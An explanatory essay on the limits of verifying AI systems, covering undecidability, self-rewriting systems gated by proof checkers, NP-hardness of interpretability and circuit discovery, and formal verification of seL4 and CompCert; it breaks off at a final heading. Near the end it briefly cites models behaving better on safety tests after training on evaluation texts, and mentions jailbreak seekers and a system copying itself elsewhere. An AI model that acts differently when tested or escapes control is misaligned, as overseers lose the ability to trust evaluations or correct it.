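A yes-or-no question about a single program cannot be undecidable in the technical sense. The program either harms someone or does not, so either a checker that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right about it. People may still be unable to find out which answer is right, or to prove it.

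Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle about Turing machines, which are simple computers that read and write symbols on a tape. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked, in effect, for the maximum number of steps a machine with a given number of internal states can run on a blank tape before it stops. No algorithm can answer this for every number of states, because the answers would solve the halting problem for blank tapes. If a machine were still running after the maximum number of steps, it would never stop. In 2021 mathematicians knew the answer only for machines with up to four states, and about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved.

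*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the five-state maximum is 47,176,870 steps. The proof had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. Since no checker works for all machines, members of an online collaboration wrote many partial ones, each suited to a large family of machines. Thirteen machines remained and needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps. The program Coq checked the whole proof.

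Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present" in 1963. Allen Brady published a solution in 1983, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

Some machines with six states are hard to check. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the six-state case as unsolved. To settle it, mathematicians must find out whether a machine called Antihydra ever stops. This resembles the Collatz problem, a notoriously difficult question about what happens when a simple rule is applied to a number repeatedly. CSER wrote that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Antihydra may not be unpredictable in principle, but it shows that a tiny program can be very hard to predict.

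Larger machines can encode famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, is false. Proving that this machine runs forever is therefore as hard as proving the hypothesis. Another machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, proving that it does requires assumptions beyond ZF.

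For a given set of axioms, there are particular programs whose behaviour nobody can prove from those axioms. To use this against an AI system, a sceptic would have to show that the system's safety depends on behaviour that can't be proved in this way, and Alfonseca and colleagues do not show this.

### Four ways out

A checker can be allowed to answer "don't know". Suppose it must verify that a program never divides by zero, but it tracks only whether numbers are positive, negative or zero. For any whole number x, x<sup>2</sup> is zero or positive, so x<sup>2</sup> + 1 is positive and the checker approves dividing by it. The number x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 is also always positive, but this checker cannot prove it, because subtracting x could give any sign. It returns "don't know", and the programmer has to rewrite the line or find another proof.

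Such a checker rejects some safe programs but never approves an unsafe one. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that, at best, people will have to accept a small rate of error, which is true only if the checker must always answer yes or no. Almost all the partial checkers for five-state machines used a similar approximation. They replaced the exact set of situations a machine passes through with a larger, simpler set, and showed that the machine does not stop in any of them.

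Another way to avoid the halting problem is to restrict the class of programs. In some programming languages, every loop must fix its number of repetitions before it starts, as in "repeat 100 times". Every program in such a language stops, but some useful programs can't be written in it.

Even if programs are guaranteed to halt, other questions about them can be undecidable when their inputs can be of any size. For example, a program could read a number n, run P for n steps, and misbehave if P has stopped by then. This program stops on every input, but it misbehaves on some input exactly when P stops, so a checker that could always tell whether such programs ever misbehave would solve the halting problem.

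Limits on time and memory remove the undecidability. A device with ten bits of memory and no input has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible states. If it has not stopped after 1,024 steps, it must have been in the same state twice, so it will loop forever. Real computers also have finite memory, so the same method works on them in principle. But a computer with a million bits has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states, far too many to go through.

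Programmers can also build a system together with its proof. If a program starts with an even number and can only add two or multiply by a whole number, we know without running it that its result will be even, however long the program is. Engineers have proved far more demanding properties of a real operating-system kernel, seL4. Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must handle any program, including those written to defeat it. Programmers who write their own proofs can avoid writing programs that are hard to prove anything about.

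### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties and requiring the systems to always halt. An ordinary neural network always halts, because each layer performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its inputs are L bits long, there are 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs, and someone could in principle check every one.

A chatbot runs its network repeatedly, producing a piece of text each time, until it produces an end marker. The marker might never come, so developers set a maximum number of steps. An AI agent puts the chatbot inside another loop so that it can plan, act and look at the results. This loop might also run forever, and Melo and colleagues would limit it too.

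Melo and colleagues also suggest a method that takes less work than checking every input. A separate program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. For example, if a network sets doses for a drug dispenser and the judge replaces any dose above 10 milligrams with zero, the dispenser will never give more than 10 milligrams at once, whatever the network outputs. It could still give ten such doses in an hour, unless the judge also checks earlier doses. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge, which is the problem of writing the specification.

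Another of their suggestions is to give the system a goal that penalises running time so heavily that stopping eventually becomes the better choice. This is weaker than a step counter, which works whatever the system's goals are. The penalty guarantees halting only if the system pursues the goal it was given, which is what they set out to ensure.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the problem remains even for finite machines. (Artificial general intelligence means AI with broad abilities, not just one narrow skill.) He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement is true of all finite structures, whatever their size. A structure here is a collection of things with relations between them, such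 as people in a queue.

This proof also starts from the halting problem. We can record a program's run as a grid, in which each row shows the computer's memory at one step. The statement "no grid that follows this program's rules ends with the program stopping" holds for all finite grids exactly when the program never stops. If the program stops after 500 steps, for example, a grid with about 500 rows makes the statement false. An algorithm that could decide all such statements would therefore solve the halting problem.

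Gumbau Mezquita concludes that Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty from a single system to all finite systems. He grants that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the search may take too long to complete. For a system with fixed limits, Melo and colleagues need only that concession.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem also allows proofs that cover systems of every finite size. For example, we can prove that every nonempty finite queue has somebody at the front without examining all possible queues. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all statements, just as Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. Gumbau Mezquita wants a guarantee about all finite systems on the grounds that an AI that rewrites itself might turn into any of them.

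### Systems that rewrite themselves

Suppose version 1 of a program only installs version 2, and version 2 runs another program, P, and then deletes the user's files. Version 1 does no damage itself, but the system will stay harmless only if P never stops. So no algorithm can tell, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite.

Gumbau Mezquita reaches a similar result by treating "the rewrite leaves safety unchanged" as a property of a program's behaviour and applying Rice's theorem to it. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety guarantee. This does not follow, because if the drug dispenser's network rewrites itself every night but cannot alter the judge, the dispenser's behaviour can keep changing forever and no version will give more than 10 milligrams at once. He accepts that limiting the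 permitted rewrites can avoid his theorem, but this would somewhat reduce the system's ability to improve.

He also claims that, under the conditions of his theorem, no algorithm can predict whether the next version will be safe, even if we know the present one is safe. One of his examples contradicts this. In it, "safe" means that a program answers every input, and the rewrite produces a program that answers at most one input. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so if we know the present version is safe, we can predict that the next one will not be.

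He is right that for any finite set of test inputs, someone can write a program that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. But he extends this result to every checker that finishes its work, overlooking checkers that read the code. For example, the proof about the dispenser's judge covers every dose the network could propose.

A stricter rule would let the system install a new version of itself only if that version came with a proof that its own actions are safe, and kept the same checker and the same rule. A short program can check a proof line by line and always finishes. Meanwhile, the old version keeps running. If the first version is safe and the rules of proof are sound, every later version will be safe too.

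In the example with P, version 2 would need a proof that P never stops. If P stops, no such proof exists, so the checker rejects the rewrite. It also rejects the rewrite if P runs forever but nobody can prove it, even though the rewrite is then harmless. The rule therefore works despite undecidability, but it blocks some improvements.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar scheme and grants that the checking can stay fast. He objects that the logical obstacle remains, because there is no general guarantee for the next version. But the system may make only the rewrites that come with a proof, so no one has to predict the result of every possible rewrite. He also argues that only another general AI could adequately supervise a general AI, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor. A proof checker avoids this regress because it can be far simpler than the system that finds the proofs, and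 people can verify it once.

Gödel's second theorem becomes a problem if the system can also replace the checker. The system would have to show that the new checker's rules of proof are trustworthy, but consistent rules cannot prove the consistency of rules at least as strong as themselves. People would have to keep the checker fixed or decide for themselves whether to trust a new one.

The rule also requires an exact definition of "safe" and someone who can find the proofs. If the next version of an AI comes from further training, the proof has to cover billions of newly adjusted weights. If nobody can produce such proofs, the rule will block almost every rewrite, even though no theorem rules them out.

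## Hard in the worst case

A neural network of fixed size has finitely many possible inputs, so most precise questions about it are decidable, but checking every input might take longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists have proved that several questions about training and explaining networks are NP-hard. Some of them conclude that nobody will answer these questions for large networks, but that follows only if the networks people train are among the hard cases.

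### Satisfiability solvers

Hard cases and ordinary ones can be very far apart, as decades of work on a problem called satisfiability, or SAT, have shown. A SAT problem has variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions, called clauses. Each clause offers some alternatives, and at least one of them has to hold. For example:

- A or B
- not A, or C
- not B, or not C

If we make A true, the second clause forces C to be true, and the third then forces B to be false. All three clauses hold, so the problem has a solution. With 100 variables there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible settings. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and anyone can check a proposed solution quickly.

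Programs called SAT solvers nevertheless handle very large problems. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that people routinely use them in computer security and theorem proving. It also quotes figures that Jussi Rintanen published in 2012 for planning problems translated into SAT. One problem about satellites had almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, and Rintanen's program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

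A typical solver guesses the value of one variable and works out everything that the guess forces, as in the example above. When it reaches a contradiction, it traces which guesses caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. If only two guesses caused the contradiction, the new clause rules out a quarter of all possible settings. In problems from industry, a contradiction can often be traced to a few guesses, because engineers build things from parts that each affect only a few others.

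Some much smaller problems remain very hard. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a<sup>2</sup> + b<sup>2</sup> = c<sup>2</sup> all have the same colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The SAT problem had fewer than 8,000 variables, yet solving it took 800 processors about two days.

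Random problems can also be hard. If each clause has three alternatives chosen at random, the most difficult problems have about 4.3 clauses per variable. Problems with far fewer clauses have many solutions, and with far more, solvers reach contradictions early. Near that ratio, the usual solvers can fail on a problem with a thousand variables if it has no solution. Solvers also make little progress on problems that amount to reversing a strong cryptographic function, because cryptographers design these functions to have no structure that a search could use.

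Hardness can also depend on the method. Eleven pigeons obviously cannot fit into ten holes with one pigeon per hole, and a program that can count can prove this immediately, even for much larger numbers. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the style of reasoning behind most SAT solvers, needs proofs of such facts that grow exponentially with the number of pigeons.

The number of variables and the NP-completeness of SAT are therefore poor guides to how hard a particular SAT problem is. The three clauses above are easy to solve because none has more than two alternatives, and a known method is always fast on such problems.

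### Can a machine learn to be human-like?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by training it on data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. They reason that if the task is intractable even for Dr. Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data.

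Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that picks behaviour a person might show. The standard is very low:

probability that A picks a suitable behaviour ≥ (suitable behaviours ÷ all behaviours) + ε

The fraction is the success rate of a random choice. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would suit a situation, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeds 2% of the time might be good enough. The margin ε can even shrink as situations become more complicated, as long as it does not shrink too fast.

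The Ingenia theorem states that this is intractable, and its proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input to that problem is a supply of examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no label. It is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling which of the two is true is NP-hard.

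Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect short program would have to exist, because when none exists, no program that short beats chance. If the program did not beat chance, we would conclude that no perfect short program exists. The learning method would solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which most specialists believe is impossible.

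From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they call existing systems decoys.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the reduction. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work only on data about human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any fast program, including one that computes the labels with a cryptographic function. A method could learn how people hold conversations and still fail on those labels, so its existence would not provide a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

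The proof uses no fact about human behaviour. Guerzhoy points out that we could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics. The same proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, yet neural networks have been doing so since 2012.

In reply to examples of successful AI, van Rooij and colleagues accept that current systems are impressive but say that their performance cannot scale up to human level. Small cases of an NP-hard problem can still be solved, so success on ImageNet, a single collection of a fixed size, does not quite refute them. Guerzhoy's other example is harder to answer. A machine can easily learn to tell whether an image is brighter than average grey, however large the images are, yet the proof would imply that this is impossible too.

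Another possible defence is that human behaviour may be varied enough to include the hard patterns. Van Rooij and colleagues describe human-level intelligence as the ability to apply arbitrary beliefs to arbitrary new problems. They also limit the theorem to data that a fast process can generate, which presumably includes human behaviour if thinking is a form of computation. But Guerzhoy replies that this limit still allows much that people would never produce, such as ungrammatical strings of words.

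He also doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. They can use pen and paper, but the pattern may become much easier to learn if the data include the written steps, and the task may become unnatural if the data leave them out. For instance, no machine could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret, random key as long as the message, but that doesn't prevent a machine from learning how people behave.

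Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would first need a mathematical definition of "human-like" and would also have to account for learning methods favouring some patterns over others. Image-recognition networks, for example, check every part of a picture for the same small pattern, which suits photographs. The original theorem covers a learner that must handle any pattern, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple programs are hard to learn from examples.

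He concludes only that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved it infeasible for machines to learn human-like behaviour, and he acknowledges that nobody has proved it feasible. He compares their reasoning to calling one particular SAT problem intractable because SAT is NP-complete, without checking whether that problem belongs to an easy family.

The idealised conditions do not make the argument sound either. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier by providing perfect data, but harder by allowing data of any kind. A proof that this task is hard therefore does not show that the real task is at least as hard.

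### Which explanations are hard to find

After training a network, the next problem is to explain its decisions. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that uses a machine to accept or reject papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, or for the fewest facts that were enough for the rejection, such as a length over ten pages and a very small font. The author might also ask how many papers with certain features the machine would accept.

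Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard it is to answer such questions about three kinds of model. One kind, the decision diagram, is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which no path repeats a question.

| Question | Decision diagram | One-layer network | Network with more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Fewest facts that settle the decision | NP-complete | fast | harder still |
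| Number of matching cases accepted | fast | at least as hard as counting SAT solutions | at least as hard as counting SAT solutions |

"Harder still" means specialists believe the problem would remain hard even for a computer that could solve any SAT problem instantly. Someone who proposes a short list of facts must also show that no change to the remaining facts would alter the decision, which is itself a hard search.

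The results are consistent with the common view that networks with several layers are harder to interpret than flowcharts. But finding the fewest facts that settle a decision is NP-complete even for a flowchart, and people use flowcharts without difficulty. They can follow the path for a particular case, and the answers along it settle the decision. A smaller set of answers might also settle it, but the ones on the path are usually good enough.

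Barceló and colleagues say they do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. Their results concern the best possible answer to an exact question, and a person can often understand a decision without having that answer.

### The smallest circuit

Interpretability researchers also want to know which parts of a network produce a behaviour. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when researchers remove everything else. The whole network always qualifies, so researchers look for a small circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that finding the smallest one is NP-hard, whether it must match the network's output on one given input or on all inputs (*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, 2024).

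One of their proofs translates the clique problem into a question about circuits. A clique is a group in which everyone knows everyone else, and the problem, which is NP-hard, is to decide whether a set of people contains a clique of a given size k.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara all know one another, while Dan knows only Cara. There are four people and four pairs of acquaintances, and we want to know whether there is a clique of three. We can build a network with four layers and ten neurons:

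1. One input neuron, which we set to 1.
2. Four person neurons, which each copy the input.
3. Four pair neurons, one for each pair of acquaintances. Each adds the values of its two people, subtracts 1 and turns a negative result into zero. It gives 1 if both people are present and 0 if either is missing.
4. One output neuron, which adds the pair neurons, subtracts 3 and answers "yes" if the result is zero or more.

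The whole network computes 4 − 3 = 1 and answers "yes". We remove neurons, counting each missing one as zero, and try to get the same answer with only eight. This smaller circuit needs the input and output neurons, which leaves six. At least three of those must be working pair neurons, so at most three are left for people. Three people form three working pairs only if they all know one another. Ann, Ben and Cara do, so the circuit exists.

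If Ben knew Dan instead of Cara, there would still be four people, four pairs and ten neurons, but no clique of three. Any three pairs would then involve all four people, so the smallest sufficient circuit would have 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 neurons.

The same construction works for any number of people. A clique of size k exists exactly when the network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons, which is 8 when k is 3. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit in every network would therefore also find cliques quickly. The network always has four layers, so the problem remains hard even for shallow networks.

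Adolfi and colleagues conclude that full access to a network's insides does not alone make the search fast, though some researchers had hoped such access would make networks much easier to study than brains. But the network above is a hand-encoded puzzle. The proof shows that some networks are hard to analyse, but it does not show that training produces networks like them.

### Close answers and easier questions

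A nearly smallest circuit would often do just as well. Adolfi and colleagues showed that no fast method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, unless every NP problem has a fast method. Suppose a fast method always came within five neurons. We could join six copies of a network so that a sufficient circuit has to solve the same clique problem in every copy. The method's circuit would have at most five extra neurons, so at least one copy would have none, and that copy would give the exact answer.

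They also ruled out fast methods that can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest circuit's size, such as 10%, 1% or 0.1%. Under standard assumptions, no fast randomised method gives the right answer with high probability on every network either. These results leave open a fast method that always finds a circuit at most, say, ten times the size of the smallest, which might still be useful, or one that does well on most of the networks people train.

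In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham looked for easier questions. One is how to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. We can list the neurons in any order and look for a point where removing the next one changes the answer. Removing no neurons keeps the answer and removing all of them changes it, so we can find such a point by repeatedly halving the list. This takes about 30 tests for a network with a billion neurons.

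The result depends on the order in which we try the neurons. If we start with Dan in the ten-neuron network and then remove the Cara–Dan pair, we reach the eight-neuron circuit. But if we start with Ann, removing it breaks the network, and the method returns all ten neurons with Ann marked as essential. This correctly answers the easier question but hardly narrows down the network.

Another easy task is to find neurons that respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every example of something else. Researchers only have to run the examples and compare the neurons' responses.

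Adolfi and colleagues also showed that the search for a small circuit on one input can be translated into SAT, so researchers can try SAT solvers on it. Searching for a circuit that works on all inputs is probably harder than SAT, and they think this partly explains why circuits that pass tests on chosen inputs often fail on others. Some trained networks may have a structure that makes the search easy, but they think the existing evidence suggests otherwise, because current methods often disagree about which circuit is responsible. That evidence is indirect, since the methods could also disagree because they are poor. They write that their results "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models".

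### Circuits with proofs

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) found circuits in small image-recognition networks and proved that they work. The usual method removes parts one at a time and checks that the output hardly changes on sample images. But a circuit can pass this check and still fail after a tiny change to one of the images.

Hadad and colleagues instead joined the circuit to a copy of the whole network, gave both the same input, and used a verification program to try to prove that their outputs stay close for every image in a small range around the samples. If the proof succeeded, they permanently removed the part they were testing. Otherwise they put it back and tried the next. Verification is itself NP-complete for common kinds of network, but the program worked on the networks they tested.

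The table gives averages over 100 circuits for each set of images. Sizes are in neurons for the digits and in filters for the other sets. A filter is a group of neurons that detects one pattern anywhere in the image.

| Images | Size, usual method | Still accurate across the range | Size, with proof | Time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
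| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The usual method took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the range. None of the circuits with proofs failed anywhere in the range, and they were only slightly larger.

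A method that removes parts from a circuit one at a time can get stuck. Suppose a circuit has one part that computes the right answer and two others that cancel each other out. Removing either of the two spoils the result, so the method keeps both, even though removing both would be safe. Hadad and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. They also found conditions that guarantee this property, which involve testing the circuit with many possible values for the parts outside it, not just zero.

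A blocking set is a set of parts whose removal breaks the behaviour. Every working circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set, so finding these sets helps show how small a circuit could be. In the acquaintance network, the input, the output, Ann, Ben and Cara are each a blocking set on their own, so no circuit can have fewer than five neurons.

Larger blocking sets raise this limit. Removing any two pair neurons breaks the network, and so does removing Dan together with any pair from the triangle. The smallest set that contains at least one neuron from each of these combinations has eight members, the same eight as before.

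Choosing the smallest such set is also NP-complete, but Hadad and colleagues used a solver from the same family as SAT solvers. In some of their runs, the circuit they found by removing parts one at a time was as small as the limit allowed. So for at least some small trained networks, researchers can find a smallest circuit and prove that no smaller one exists.

These proofs cover small ranges around particular images, and the networks are tiny compared with a chatbot's. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs cannot yet handle the most advanced models. Proving a circuit also does not explain what its parts do, but it shows researchers where to look and guarantees that, within the range, they have left out nothing that matters much.

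### Changing the problem

Branwen's essay answers a broader argument, by the writer Ramez Naam and others, that AI cannot become far more capable than people because most interesting problems get much harder as they get larger. Branwen replies that hardness proofs usually concern methods that must be exact, work on every case and never rely on chance, and people can drop any of these requirements.

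The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, is NP-hard. But programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 had found a route through 1,904,711 places that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

People can also change the problem. For example, barcodes on the floor can guide a warehouse robot that navigates less well than a person. NP-hardness limits people as much as machines, so it does not show that machines will stay near human level. A chess program rated 3,358 should score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2,882, though neither can work out perfect play.

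*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies which facts about an input are enough to make a machine's decision likely, and shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Suppose a bank approves 90 out of 100 applicants, including all 80 with high incomes and 10 of the 20 with low incomes. Consider an approved applicant with a low income. Given no facts about the applicant, the probability of approval is 90%. Given the low income, it falls to 50%. For a single decision, then, adding a true fact can make an explanation worse, so a search cannot safely drop facts one by one.

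Averaged over all applicants, requiring a second applicant to share more facts with the first never lowers the chance that both get the same decision. Two applicants picked at random get the same decision with a probability of 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 82%. If the second must have the same income level as the first, this rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. A program can therefore start with all the facts and drop each one it doesn't need, until none of the rest can be dropped.

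Bassan and colleagues proved that this can be done quickly for any model, including a neural network, when the average is over a fixed set of data. The answer describes the model's behaviour on those data and may not hold for inputs unlike them. The corresponding problem for a single decision is NP-hard.

### What hardness still rules out

If specialists are right that NP-hard problems have no fast general method, nobody will write a program that quickly finds the smallest sufficient circuit in every network. More computing power or a more intelligent AI will not change this, although both can help people handle more cases.

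The limit matters most when someone has a reason to choose a hard case. Branwen mentions a common sorting method that is usually fast, but an attacker can make it very slow by choosing the data. Similarly, someone could build a network around a difficult puzzle, and an inspector could not rely on the methods that work for ordinary networks.

Hardness also affects what researchers can conclude from a failed search. A SAT solver that finishes without finding a solution has proved that none exists. Most circuit-finding methods try only some of the possibilities, so they can miss a small circuit that does exist.

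## Proving programs and networks correct

Even if the systems people build avoid the worst cases, they may still be too large for anyone to prove correct. Three computer scientists argued this about ordinary software in 1979, and others now argue the same about neural networks. Engineers have since tried to verify both.

### Proofs that nobody would read

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Colleagues read the proof, restate it in their own terms and use it in other work, and they find mistakes along the way, sometimes only after years. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

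They argued that proofs about programs would never go through this process because such proofs are long and dull. Even a "puny" program needs dozens of pages of tiny steps, which nobody would read. They concluded that verifying any system large and flexible enough for a real task was a "basic impossibility", even for missile systems or air-traffic control, where people would pay almost any price.

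"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argued that machines were unlikely to help with verification. It predicted that an automatic verifier, if anybody built one, would reject every real program, because every large human artifact has faults. It also argued that there was no reason to think a proof about one version of a program would help with the next, since changing a single line can break a program.

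Allan Pomerantz, who managed business computing at a Philadelphia company, thanked the journal for explaining why he should not look for proofs of his programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport sent a critical reply. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he wrote that the three had compared a reasonable engineering approach with a view of verification held only by its most naive supporters, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

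### Two proofs of real software

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Sydney completed a correctness proof of seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps other programs apart. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, give its size as 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly code. The proof has roughly 200,000 lines and the original work took about 20 person-years, or about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of C.

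The proof shows that the C code never does anything its specification forbids. A program called Isabelle checks every step, so nobody has to read the proof's 200,000 lines. People still have to read the specification, about 4,900 lines, and trust the small part of Isabelle that does the checking. De Millo and colleagues were wrong to assume that a proof is worthless unless people read it.

While proving the C code correct, the team also found 144 defects, in addition to the 16 that testing had uncovered. When the team added a simple new function, writing it took a day and updating the proof took less than a week. A much larger extension took one and a half to two person-years to verify, about a third of the effort they had already spent. So changes can take a lot of work, but the team did not have to start the proof again each time.

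The original proof holds only if the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code work correctly. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed the need to trust the compiler, which translates C code into instructions the processor can run, by proving that the translated program matches the C code. The proof still depends on the hardware. In 2018 researchers published Meltdown, an attack that exploits many Intel processors to read the kernel's memory. The seL4 developers had to add a defence, although their proof contained no error.

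Xavier Leroy took another approach to the compiler problem and built CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the translated program behaves like the original. By 2009 CompCert had about 42,000 lines in the proof language Coq, three-quarters of them proof, and had taken about three person-years. Two years later Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested several compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. They found a few in the parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but none in the verified parts after six years of processor time.

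De Millo and colleagues were right that most software would remain unproved. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and the seL4 team kept its own kernel small partly to make a proof possible. But a small proved part can protect a large system even when the rest is unproved. In a US military research programme, hired attackers who already controlled one part of a helicopter's onboard computer could not get into the other parts, because seL4 kept them separate.

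### Proofs written by AI

Such proofs mainly require expert labour, and AI can now do some of it. Zhang and colleagues trained a fairly small language model, with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, each with an explanation. The model then proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs were not in its training data. The best earlier result was 27.06%, which other researchers obtained with GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems.

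A model that makes mistakes is still useful, because Isabelle rejects every faulty proof. These figures do not show that AI halved the work, because the theorems left over are probably harder than average, and people had already decided what to prove, written the theorems and supplied the relevant definitions and earlier results. But the model was tiny by the standards of 2026, so larger ones can probably do better.

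AI helps much more with finding a proof than with deciding what to prove. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas based an argument against a very large system on the difficulty of the second task.

### Parnas and the missile shield

President Reagan had proposed a shield that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Parnas joined a panel that was to advise on its computers, then resigned and explained in a series of short essays why nobody could trust its software. He had worked on military software for years and did not object to such work in general. His argument relied on particular features of this system:

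- **Unknown requirements.** The software had to tell warheads from decoys, but nobody could know what either would look like before the battle.
- **An adversary.** The enemy would design its missiles to defeat the shield, and would attack the sensors, computers and communication links.
- **No realistic test.** Only a nuclear war would show how the whole system behaved in a nuclear war.
- **No time for repairs.** The battle would be over in an hour or so, whereas programmers usually fix large systems over months of real use.

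Parnas also considered whether proofs could replace testing. He answered that even if engineers could write proofs about programs of this size, they would have no adequate specification to prove the programs against.

The Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the programme, replied in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the designers avoided central control. It argued that many loosely connected battle stations could work mostly on their own, and that engineers could test one station and infer how the rest would perform. Parnas objected that each station would still face the same unknown decoys, and that the stations would have to coordinate to be effective.

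Supporters also said that the shield did not have to be perfect. If each of three layers stopped 90% of the missiles that reached it, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, would get through. This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, and a decoy that works against one layer may well work against the others.

In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with Parnas. It saw a significant probability that the shield would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. The United States never built the shield, so the prediction remains untested.

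A smaller system later failed in the way he had described. In February 1991 a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours, longer than its designers had expected, and a rounding error in its timekeeping had grown to a third of a second. The battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers the day before the corrected software arrived.

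The argument has held up better than De Millo and colleagues' argument because it identifies information that the engineers needed and could not get. Better programming tools would not have helped them find out what the decoys looked like.

Some of these premises apply to advanced AI. It has adversaries, since people constantly look for wording that will make a chatbot help with a crime. Its requirements are also partly unknown, because nobody has written down exactly what "harmless" means.

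The premise about testing applies less well, because millions of people use chatbots every day and developers can correct many failures after release. The premise does apply to situations that will arise only when AI systems have much more power than they have now. Tests can also mislead. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. Whether developers have time for repairs depends on the failure. They can withdraw a rude chatbot, but perhaps not a system that has copied itself elsewhere.

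### How to check a range of inputs

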